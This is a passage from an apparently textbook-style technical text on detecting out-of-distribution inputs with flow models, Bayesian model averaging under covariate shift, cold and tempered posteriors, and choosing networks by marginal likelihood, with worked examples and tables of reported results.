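### Testing the noise itself

Even when a flow gives a foreign image a high density, the noise values it produces may not look random. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave images of digits to a flow trained on clothing, they could recognise the digits' edges in the noise. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) bases a test for foreign images on this. If a flow is accurate, the 3,072 noise values from a familiar image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image gives enough values for a statistical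 test.

Their method first measures whether the values have the right distribution, using the Anderson-Darling statistic, which compares the sorted values with those expected from a standard normal. It then looks for correlations by calculating the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the values vary at each frequency. For independent normal noise, the standard deviation of the spectrum divided by its mean should be close to 1. Leftover edges and smooth areas concentrate power at certain frequencies and raise the ratio. The final score is

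max(F_AD(S_AD), F_CV(S_CV)),

where S_AD and S_CV are the two statistics and each F converts a statistic to its rank among familiar images kept for calibration. An image counts as foreign if either result is unusually high. Choosing the threshold on familiar images controls the rate of false alarms, provided that new familiar images come from the same distribution.

Bomatter and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed plain likelihood, typicality and a combination of several likelihood statistics when they trained flows on one image collection and tested them on another. The test doesn't need examples of foreign data, but it can't detect every kind, because two statistics can't detect every form of dependence. A less accurate flow may also let more foreign images through.

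Small choices in preparing the images can also decide the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a test in which another detector distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers who ran the test had enlarged the lower-resolution CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them. When they shrank the faces instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, so the detector had apparently been detecting blur.

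### When the best density model is not the best detector

Li and colleagues argue that density models, like classifiers, answer the wrong question for OOD detection. A density model estimates how common x is in the source, but a detector needs the probability that x came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are

[P(foreign) / P(familiar)] × [p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)].

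A model of the familiar data gives only the last denominator. The other terms require an assumption about which foreign data may arrive and how often.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar data comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density model is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean μ. Likelihood is highest at μ = 0, where the model matches the familiar distribution exactly and the AUROC is 0.855. Moving μ to −1 adds 0.5 nats to the expected log loss but raises AUROC to 0.919. As μ decreases further, AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921 while the log loss grows without limit.

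The wrong model does better because it gives large values a low likelihood and small ones a high likelihood, and the foreign data lie on the right. If the foreign data had a mean of −2 instead, the model with μ = −1 would do no better than chance, while the correct model would still have an AUROC of 0.855. The best detector therefore depends on the foreign data, and the likelihood of familiar data contains no information about them. The example gives no reason to prefer bad density models in general.

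Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with images. They treated one trained Glow model as the true source of familiar images and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. On new samples from the first model, the second had a loss of 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the first. Yet the second model was slightly better at distinguishing those samples from celebrity photographs, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

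### Choosing among density models

Likelihood can still be used to compare density models on the same target data. On house numbers, the Glow model trained on SVHN has a loss of 2.057 bits per dimension, while the one trained on CIFAR-10 has a loss of 2.389, so choosing by likelihood correctly selects the SVHN model. On handwritten digits, the model trained on MNIST likewise has a higher likelihood than the one trained on clothing. Both models in each comparison are tested on the same data, so neither the data's entropy nor the choice of coordinates can affect the ranking.

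The paradox comes from comparing one model's likelihood on different data. A hospital that finds a lower log loss on its own X-rays than on the first hospital's can't conclude that the two sets are similar, since its own may just be smoother or less varied. If it has unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals, it can train a classifier to tell them apart, as Kang and colleagues did to measure shift. The classifier's odds, adjusted for the number of X-rays from each hospital, estimate the density ratio directly.

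Held-out source likelihood is a poor way to choose a density model for detecting foreign data. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an error of 0.01 nats was enough to reverse the likelihoods, while much larger differences between models may have nothing to do with foreign data. Nalisnick and colleagues' small version of Glow had a loss of 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for the original, a difference of about 230 nats per image. Choosing by likelihood can also reject the better detector. Zhang and colleagues cite a version of Glow that uses fully connected layers instead of convolutional ones. It had a worse likelihood but was better at detecting foreign images in the difficult pairs of collections.

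Someone choosing a detector should therefore test each candidate on the kinds of foreign data it is likely to receive. For the hospital, these might include X-rays of the wrong body part, images from another manufacturer's machine and pictures uploaded by mistake. The table of corrections gives a reason to report each kind separately, because a detector with an average AUROC of 0.847 can score 0.165 on one of them.

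## Bayesian averaging over networks when inputs shift

Networks that fit the source equally well may disagree elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. A hospital that chooses one of them never sees the disagreement. A Bayesian model average keeps it. With parameters w and training data D, its prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The networks with appreciable posterior probability should agree on a familiar X-ray, because the data have ruled out those that don't. They may disagree on an unfamiliar one, and their average then has low confidence. In his talk *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, Wilson described a common expectation that such averages should behave more reasonably under covariate shift. He and his co-workers were surprised to find that good approximations to the average often predicted worse under such shift.

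### Sampling networks from the posterior

The integral has no simple formula for a neural network, so researchers draw parameter settings from the posterior and average the resulting predictions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method treats the parameters as the position of a particle and simulates its movement over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher. If the simulation runs for long enough, the particle visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

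They applied HMC to a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, with 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs as training data. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used all the photographs. The run required as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, so they recommend HMC only for studying the posterior. The table shows percentage accuracy on new photographs and on photographs distorted by the methods Ovadia and colleagues used.

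| Method | New photographs | Distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Single network, ordinary training | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| SGLD, a cheaper and less exact sampler | 89.3 | 78.8 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on the source data and the lowest on the distorted photographs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, highlight heavily pixelated photographs that a person can still recognise. The HMC average classified 44% of these correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP solution, although it was more than five percentage points more accurate than MAP on ordinary photographs.

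Similar failures appeared in smaller networks trained on MNIST digits. With one choice of prior, a convolutional network's Bayesian average did no better than chance on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Tested on SVHN house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution and the ensemble. Fully connected networks did about equally well with every method. Bayesian averaging doesn't always hurt accuracy, however. On STL-10, another photograph collection, a Bayesian average trained on CIFAR-10 did better than the MAP solution but worse than an ensemble.

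The Bayesian average does somewhat better on log loss than on accuracy. For the small CIFAR-10 networks, its log loss was better than the MAP solution's on average, but much worse than the ensemble's at high levels of distortion. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average did worse than the MAP solution on log loss, calibration and accuracy.

The hope that Bayesian averaging would bring caution was partly right, because the HMC average was slightly better than an ensemble at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used the average's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 for SVHN, compared with 0.853 for an ensemble on both. A specialised detector reached 0.991 on SVHN. The HMC average was also much worse than the ensemble at classifying distorted images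 of familiar things.

### Weights that never affect the likelihood

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which we can represent by the value zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that training data can't change the distribution of a weight that connects one of these pixels to a hidden unit.

1. The hidden unit receives w times the pixel's value, which is zero in every training image. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on w, so p(D | w, r) = p(D | r).
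2. Suppose the prior treats w as independent of the other parameters, so p(w, r) = p(w) p(r). Bayes' rule then gives p(w, r | D) = p(w) · [p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)].
3. The bracket is the posterior of r. Integrating over r turns it into 1 and leaves p(w | D) = p(w).

The posterior of w equals its prior no matter how many such images arrive, whether together or one after another. The marginal likelihood p(D) cannot guide the choice of prior for w either, because it is the same for every choice. By contrast, the MAP solution sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero under the usual normal prior.

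Now suppose 100 of these pixels light up with an intensity of 1, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of 100 independent weights has a variance of 100 × 0.01 = 1. Each hidden unit therefore receives extra noise with a standard deviation of 1, and this noise differs between sampled networks. In the MAP solution, the extra input is zero.

In a linear model, averaging would cancel this noise because positive and negative contributions balance, but a ReLU unit blocks the negative ones. If the unit would otherwise receive an input of zero, the noise raises its average output to 0.40, and later layers receive signals unlike those in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also prove, under some conditions, that once such a pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's predicted class depends only on the network's weights and not on the rest of the image. If those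 predictions are spread evenly over ten digits, the average gives each digit a probability of about 0.10, even though people can still read the image.

This caution is justified given the prior, which allows a bright corner pixel to affect the answer in many ways, because the training images provide no evidence about what such a pixel means. But hardly anyone believes this about digits, and engineers choose independent normal weights mainly for convenience. The MAP solution also has no evidence behind it when it ignores the corner pixels. It works well under noise or fog because those pixels are irrelevant to the digit, but it would ignore them even if they were relevant.

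### From black pixels to linear dependencies

Engineers could simply delete pixels that are always black. But the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear equation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

The last term is zero in training, so the data constrain w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂. If the two weights have independent normal priors with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, and the earlier proof applies to the difference. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, this pair alone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 when the two pixels differ by 1 in a new image, while the MAP solution sets w₁ equal to w₂ and adds no noise.

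For any other linear equation, we can rotate the coordinates so that the constant combination of pixels becomes a single coordinate. A normal prior with equal variances is the same after the rotation, so the proof still works.

The combination only needs to be nearly constant. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, a weight's posterior precision (one divided by its variance) is its prior precision plus nv, where n is the number of examples and v is the variance of the weight's input. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 gives a prior precision of 100. If v is one in a million, 50,000 examples add only 0.05, so the posterior is almost identical to the prior.

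Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation. In directions along which the MNIST images hardly vary, the HMC weights closely followed the prior, while the MAP weights were near zero. When they added noise to the images along the 50 directions of least variance, the Bayesian average over fully connected networks lost accuracy, while the MAP solution's accuracy barely changed. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variance, the two were about equally robust.

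A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so no weight belongs to one corner pixel. The dependencies between pixels within each small patch matter instead. Random noise breaks these dependencies, but shifting a digit sideways preserves them, and the convolutional Bayesian networks performed well on shifted digits.

Very small training sets can cause the same problem without a shift, because more combinations of pixels are constant across the training set by chance. With 50 training digits, a Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the MAP solution was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, their accuracies were 90.3% and 90.2%.

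### Why ensembles and rough approximations do better

An ordinary ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions, each of which has small weights in the directions that the data don't constrain. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, pushes these weights towards zero. Even without it, they stay near their initial values, which are normally small. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues removed the penalty and started from larger weights, the networks became less robust to most distortions. Some of an ensemble's robustness therefore comes from weight decay and small initial weights, which are independent of the likelihood.

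Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation to the posterior, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. It can't represent a posterior in which w₁ + w₂ is precisely known but w₁ − w₂ is not, so it often avoids the problem by accident. It still has the problem with pixels that are always black, because each of their weights can match its prior separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a fully connected network on MNIST.

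| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field approximation | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Random noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightened | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Striped | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 among samplers that use less compute than HMC. Two refined versions of SGLD matched HMC's predictions more closely than plain SGLD did, but were less accurate on distorted photographs, at 76.4% and 73.4% compared with 78.8% for plain SGLD. Good results from an approximate Bayesian method under shift are therefore weak evidence for exact Bayesian averaging, because the approximation itself may be what helps.

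### Priors that use the training inputs

If the prior causes the problem, changing it should help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for the first layer's weights. It is normal with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the weights have a prior variance of αv + ε. If the inputs are constant in that direction, only ε remains. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 black pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

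EmpCov made the fully connected MNIST network and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network more robust, especially to noise, and brought them close to ensembles of ten networks. But the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than the MAP solution on photographs with altered contrast. For the convolutional MNIST network, EmpCov raised accuracy under random noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but hardly helped with brightness or fog.

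Brightness and fog change the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to the filter's output. If the 25 weights of a 5 × 5 filter are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness distortion raises the average pixel value by 1.44 units, so it typically shifts the output by about 0.7.

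The researchers therefore designed a second prior that keeps this sum close to zero. With this prior, the Bayesian average matched or beat the MAP solution on every MNIST distortion except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. But they chose the prior after seeing which distortions caused trouble. The result shows that a prior can protect against a shift someone has anticipated, but it gives little reason to expect protection against unanticipated shifts.

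### Whether the sampler covered the posterior

If HMC failed to sample the posterior properly, its poor results under shift may not reflect exact Bayesian averaging. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared runs from different starting points using a statistic called R̂, which is close to 1 when the runs agree. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. It was also small for most individual weights but very large for some, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs sampled from different distributions over the weights.

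Sampling runs can agree in their predictions without sampling the posterior correctly, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Simple functions may correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones, in which case a correct sampler would spend more time in the regions containing those settings. A sampler that jumped quickly between small regions could produce similar predictions in every run and still oversample complicated networks that generalise badly. On this view, exact Bayesian updating should never do worse than ordinary training, so when Bayesian averaging does worse, the cause is an inaccurate sampler.

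That last premise is too strong. A Bayesian average has the lowest expected loss if the prior and the likelihood are right, but it can do worse than another method on a particular task for which the prior is wrong. HMC was about six percentage points better than ordinary training on new CIFAR-10 photographs and fell behind only under shift. If the sampler had favoured networks that generalise badly, we would expect worse results on those photographs too. Some of the disagreement between weights may also be harmless, since swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions.

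Because the proof about black pixels doesn't involve a sampler, even a perfect sampler would have to draw those weights from the prior, and HMC did so in the MNIST networks. But the proof doesn't show how much accuracy a large network loses this way, so poor sampling could still explain part of the gap between 44% and 69% on pixelated photographs.

### Cold posteriors

Bayesian networks have also done worse than expected without any deliberate shift. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the posterior to a power that depends on a temperature T:

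p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power, and as T approaches zero the posterior concentrates on the MAP solutions. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold.

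With the right prior and likelihood, a temperature of T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. But a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had much better accuracy and log loss with T below 0.1, and at T = 1 the average over networks did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause of the cold posterior effect in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. On small artificial problems with data generated from the prior, T = 1 was best, and their sampler agreed with HMC. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical ResNet-20 drawn from it assigned the same few classes to almost every photograph. Yet changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, and they left the question open.

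Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each image. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the number of original images suggests, so a lower temperature may be a reasonable correction. However, turning augmentation off lowers accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary network reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, compared with 89.6% for HMC without it.

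Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because that network was trained without it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found T = 1 best for the same network, but they used HMC and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and either difference might matter.

Later work suggests several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect separately with curation (keeping only examples with clear labels), data augmentation and the prior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior can help only if the ordinary one underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should.

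A model underfits if, for example, it assumes a noise variance of 4 when the true variance is 1. Each observation then gets a quarter of the weight it should. A cold posterior with temperature 1/4 corrects this error in the likelihood by raising the likelihood to the power 4, which restores the correct weight.

Recent evidence also points to the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied networks that learn to play simple video games by predicting future rewards. They used no data augmentation, yet lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game on which they had tuned the other settings at T = 1. The trained networks' weights had heavier tails than a normal prior, and a heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved performance. The prediction errors also didn't follow the normal distribution that the likelihood assumed.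 These networks learn from data that their own behaviour produces, so the result may not carry over to classifiers, but it rules out augmentation as the only cause.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also favour heavy-tailed priors and cite findings that such priors can weaken the effect. They still list augmentation, misspecification and network design as competing explanations.

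Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of the unused weights from 0.1 to 0.01, so the noise from 100 black pixels lighting up falls from 1 to 0.1. Some versions cool only the likelihood, which doesn't affect those weights because they don't appear in it. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues cooled the whole posterior to T = 0.01, accuracy on MNIST improved under some kinds of noise but fell on brightened and striped digits, with no significant gain on average.

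### When the posterior concentrates on a poor model

The posterior over the weight on a black pixel doesn't narrow at all. If the model is misspecified, the posterior can also narrow too much, concentrating on one wrong model when a mixture of wrong models would predict better.

Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and the only candidate models give rain a constant probability of 0.60 or 0.88. Their expected log losses are 0.612 and 0.626 nats per day. Over 1,000 days the difference adds up to about 13.7 nats, so with equal prior weights, the posterior favours the 0.60 model by roughly 900,000 to 1. The Bayesian average forecast is then practically 0.60. An equal mixture would forecast 0.74, with an expected loss of only 0.563, close to the entropy of 0.562.

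A shift can make this worse. In a town where it rains on 90% of days, the 0.60 model has a loss of 0.551 and the 0.88 model has a loss of 0.327. The 0.88 model would do better there, but it has almost no posterior weight after updating on the source data, even though it was nearly as good on the source.

One remedy is to temper the likelihood, by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

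p_η(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^η p(w).

This makes the posterior warmer, the opposite of the cold posteriors above. The table applies it to the 1,000 days.

| Power η | Odds for the 0.60 model | Average forecast | Log loss on source | Log loss in the wetter town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900,000 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.612 | 0.551 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.583 | 0.486 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.563 | 0.414 |

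Wenzel and colleagues describe related work in statistics, including SafeBayes, which Grünwald and others developed for misspecified models, and "fractional" posteriors, which other statisticians proposed to slow the concentration. But raising the likelihood to a fixed power only delays this. With η = 0.01, the odds still reach 900,000 to 1 after 100,000 days. Tempering also never changes which candidate has the higher likelihood, so it can't replace Shimodaira's density ratios, which can reverse the ranking when the inputs shift.

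Wenzel and colleagues discuss another approach, Andrés Masegosa's proposal to change the posterior's objective so that it rewards diversity among the averaged models. The resulting average can predict better than the Bayesian posterior when the model class is misspecified, because the errors of several wrong models may offset one another.

Cold and warm posteriors address different problems. A cold posterior gives the data more weight, which is appropriate when the likelihood overstates the noise, while a warm posterior gives them less, which a mixture may need when every candidate is wrong in a different way. Someone who doesn't know which problem a network has can choose the temperature on held-out data, but if those data come from the source distribution, this choice has the same weakness as any other based on source likelihood.

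### A Bayesian average or an ensemble

Some researchers hope to build safer AI systems on Bayesian models, partly because ordinary networks don't reliably quantify their uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. A Bayesian model isn't guaranteed to do so either. If it uses the usual prior over network weights, it might behave like a very large ensemble and make the same errors. When the training data contain a misleading shortcut, most of the networks that fit the data may use it. If someone has a better prior, they might be able to train ordinary networks to reflect it.

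The HMC experiments only partly support this argument. An ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as the HMC average for 91.5% of new CIFAR-10 photographs, but for only 79.3% of distorted ones. Ordinary training samples the posterior with a bias. The bias was an advantage under these shifts, but it also means that adding networks to an ensemble doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the Bayesian average.

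Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested a shortcut by altering MNIST so that ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not during testing.

| Method | Fully connected, accuracy | Fully connected, log loss | Convolutional, accuracy | Convolutional, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | 0.527 | 48.6% | 2.206 |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 0.527 | 73.0% | 1.041 |
| Bayesian average, normal prior | 90.8% | 0.598 | 64.3% | 1.326 |
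| Bayesian average, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 1.146 | 64.4% | 1.450 |

With fully connected networks, the ensemble did no better than a single network, as we would expect if its members all made the same mistakes. The Bayesian average was more accurate but had a higher log loss. With convolutional networks, the ensemble was clearly best. The EmpCov prior didn't help, because the shortcut pixels varied widely in training and so kept a large prior variance.

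There are other reasons to pursue Bayesian methods. A good approximation might one day represent the posterior with less computation than a huge ensemble, and theorists may find it easier to prove guarantees about it. People might also be able to inspect and change an explicit prior, as they did with EmpCov, though a collection of interpretable models could offer much of this benefit without exact Bayesian averaging. For now, an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train as one network, while the HMC run on a small image network took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data.

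## Choosing between networks by marginal likelihood

Even with Bayesian averaging, someone must choose the network's design and the width of the prior. Engineers usually make these choices with held-out data, but this leaves fewer labelled cases for training, and searching over many settings may take many training runs. The marginal likelihood lets them choose using only the training data.

### Averaging the likelihood over the prior

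For a model M with parameters w and training data D, the marginal likelihood is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw.

The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability of the data, averaged over parameters drawn at random from the prior. M includes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the prior's width.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe two ways to break the integral down. If the posterior is concentrated around the best setting ŵ, the integral is roughly a height times a width:

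p(D | M) ≈ p(D | ŵ, M) × (posterior width / prior width).

The ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. It is small when the data rule out most of the settings the prior allowed.

The other breakdown is exact and follows from the chain rule:

log p(D | M) = log p(D₁ | M) + log p(D₂ | D₁, M) + … + log p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁, M).

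Each term scores the model's prediction of the next observation after it has updated on all the earlier ones. Predictions made after one observation count as much as those made after a thousand.

### Hypotheses that fit equally well

The marginal likelihood can separate hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Lotfi and colleagues repeat an example from the physicist David MacKay, in which what looks like one block behind a tree could also be two blocks of equal height, side by side. If blocks come in ten equally common heights, two blocks match only one time in ten, so the observation favours a single block by 10 to 1. Similarly, general relativity allowed only one orbit for Mercury, while rival theories were compatible with many. The observed orbit matched the one general relativity predicted, so general relativity had the higher marginal likelihood.

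The marginal likelihood can also be used to learn a constraint from training data. Maximum likelihood can't, because a flexible model always fits at least as well as a constrained one. Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. A model that lets the chance of heads be anything from 0 to 1 fits best at 0.5, so it ties with a model of a fair coin. But the fair-coin model's marginal likelihood is 8 times higher, and with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses it is 80 times higher. Researchers have used this to find how many dimensions a data set really has and to learn symmetries, such as whether rotating an image leaves its label unchanged.

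### Estimating the integral for a network

The integral has no simple formula for a neural network. MacKay proposed estimating it with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP solution ŵ. If H is the matrix of curvatures of the negative log posterior at ŵ, and d is the number of parameters, the estimate is

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

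Steep curvature means a narrow posterior, which lowers the estimate of the marginal likelihood. With a million parameters, the curvature matrix H has a trillion entries, so Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, keep only the diagonal of an approximate H, or a compact block for each layer. Every few passes through the data, they pause training and adjust the prior's width in each layer to raise the estimate. After training, they compare network designs by their final estimates.

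Tuning the priors this way gave a convolutional network 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation chose the prior. With the per-layer blocks, training took about twice as long as one ordinary run, which is only enough time for cross-validation to try two settings. Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 networks of different designs on each of three image collections. The rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST.

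They also report that a network tuned by marginal likelihood was better than an ordinary one at distinguishing SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The marginal likelihood was calculated from CIFAR-10 alone, so it could not measure this ability, and the improvement may be a by-product of reduced overfitting. A test on SVHN alone also cannot show that the improvement extends to other datasets.

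The method is still in use. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, notes that people often choose hyperparameters by maximising this estimate. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the method widely used in Bayesian deep learning.

### Scoring the prior or the trained model

Lotfi and colleagues accept the marginal likelihood as a test of fixed hypotheses but object to using it to choose between trained networks. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while a user needs to know how well the model predicts after training.

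Suppose we have 100 observations with an average of 0.5, and the noise has a known standard deviation of 1. We want to estimate the mean, and we compare two normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 100.

| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior | 1 | 100 |
| Posterior mean | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0995 | 0.1000 |
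| Relative marginal likelihood | 88 | 1 |

The marginal likelihood is 88 times higher under the narrow prior than under the wide one, but the posterior means differ by only 0.005 and the two models make almost identical predictions. Most of the ratio comes from the Occam factor, which is the posterior width divided by the prior width. Both posteriors are about 0.1 wide, so the factor is a tenth for the narrow prior and a thousandth for the wide one, a ratio of 100. The ratio of marginal likelihoods is 12% lower than this because the narrow prior's density is lower at 0.5 than at its centre.

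The chain rule separates each observation's contribution to this difference. If the first observation is 0.5, it alone favours the narrow prior by 66 to 1, because the wide prior spreads the first prediction over hundreds of units. The other 99 observations together raise the odds only to 88 to 1.

In this example the choice hardly matters, but the worse model can also have the higher marginal likelihood early on. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with only three, which couldn't represent the true curve. The log marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 53.8 for the three-frequency model, or odds of about 65 billion to 1 for the wrong model. The nine-frequency model predicted better after about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood remained higher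 for the three-frequency model until there were 297.

The conflict disappeared when Lotfi and colleagues made high frequencies weaker in the prior, as they were in the data. The nine-frequency model then predicted well from both small and large samples, and its marginal likelihood was about as high as the simpler model's. But someone who already knew the right prior would have less need to use marginal likelihood to select one.

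The marginal likelihood also takes no account of the benefit of averaging different networks. An exact identity gives

log p(D | M) = (average of log p(D | w) over the posterior) − KL(posterior‖prior).

The first term is the average score of individual networks drawn from the posterior, not the score of their combined prediction. Suppose two groups of networks fit the training data equally well but make different errors. A prior that splits its weight equally between the groups has the same marginal likelihood as one that gives all its weight to one group, even though averaging across both groups might predict better.

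### Overfitting through the choice of prior

Searching over many priors can lead to overfitting, because a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution has a high marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues showed this with a Gaussian process, a model with a prior over functions, whose marginal likelihood can be calculated exactly. They generated 100 evenly spaced points and trained on the first 50. A model with a constant prior mean predicted the remaining points reasonably well, with appropriate uncertainty. They then replaced the constant with a small neural network and tuned its weights to maximize marginal likelihood. The new model fitted the training points closely, but its predictions beyond them were wrong and had low uncertainty.

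One theorem seems to protect against this. If the prior is chosen without looking at the data and the log loss is bounded, a higher marginal likelihood gives a lower upper bound on the expected loss of a network drawn from the posterior. But using the data to compare k priors adds log k to the complexity penalty, and tuning a continuous hyperparameter compares infinitely many. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

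### Why the network rankings changed

Lotfi and colleagues repeated Immer and colleagues' comparison with 25 convolutional and residual networks, again using the Laplace approximation. They fixed the prior precision (one divided by the variance) at several values. At a precision of 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As the precision fell, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

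The size of the Occam penalty makes this reversal less surprising. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior 316 times as wide, which adds 5.8 nats to the penalty for every parameter that the data determine precisely. A network that improves from guessing among CIFAR-100's 100 classes to being certain of the right one gains 4.6 nats per image, or 230,000 nats over 50,000 training images. The added penalty for an extra 40,000 precisely determined parameters would cancel that gain.

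Tuning a separate precision for each layer, as Immer and colleagues did, made the correlation positive again. When one precision was tuned for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all 25 networks but remained negative among the convolutional ones. The residual networks were better as a group, and that difference can produce a positive overall correlation even if the ranking within a group is wrong. Immer and colleagues' correlation of 0.97 also covers both groups, so it may overstate how well the method ranks similar networks. Lotfi and colleagues point out that no rule determines how many prior settings to tune.

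Another experiment used six network designs and between 250 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The correlation between marginal likelihood and test log-likelihood was positive with few photographs and negative with many. In theory, the marginal likelihood selects the correct model given enough data, if that model is among the candidates, but Lotfi and colleagues think these networks are far from having enough.

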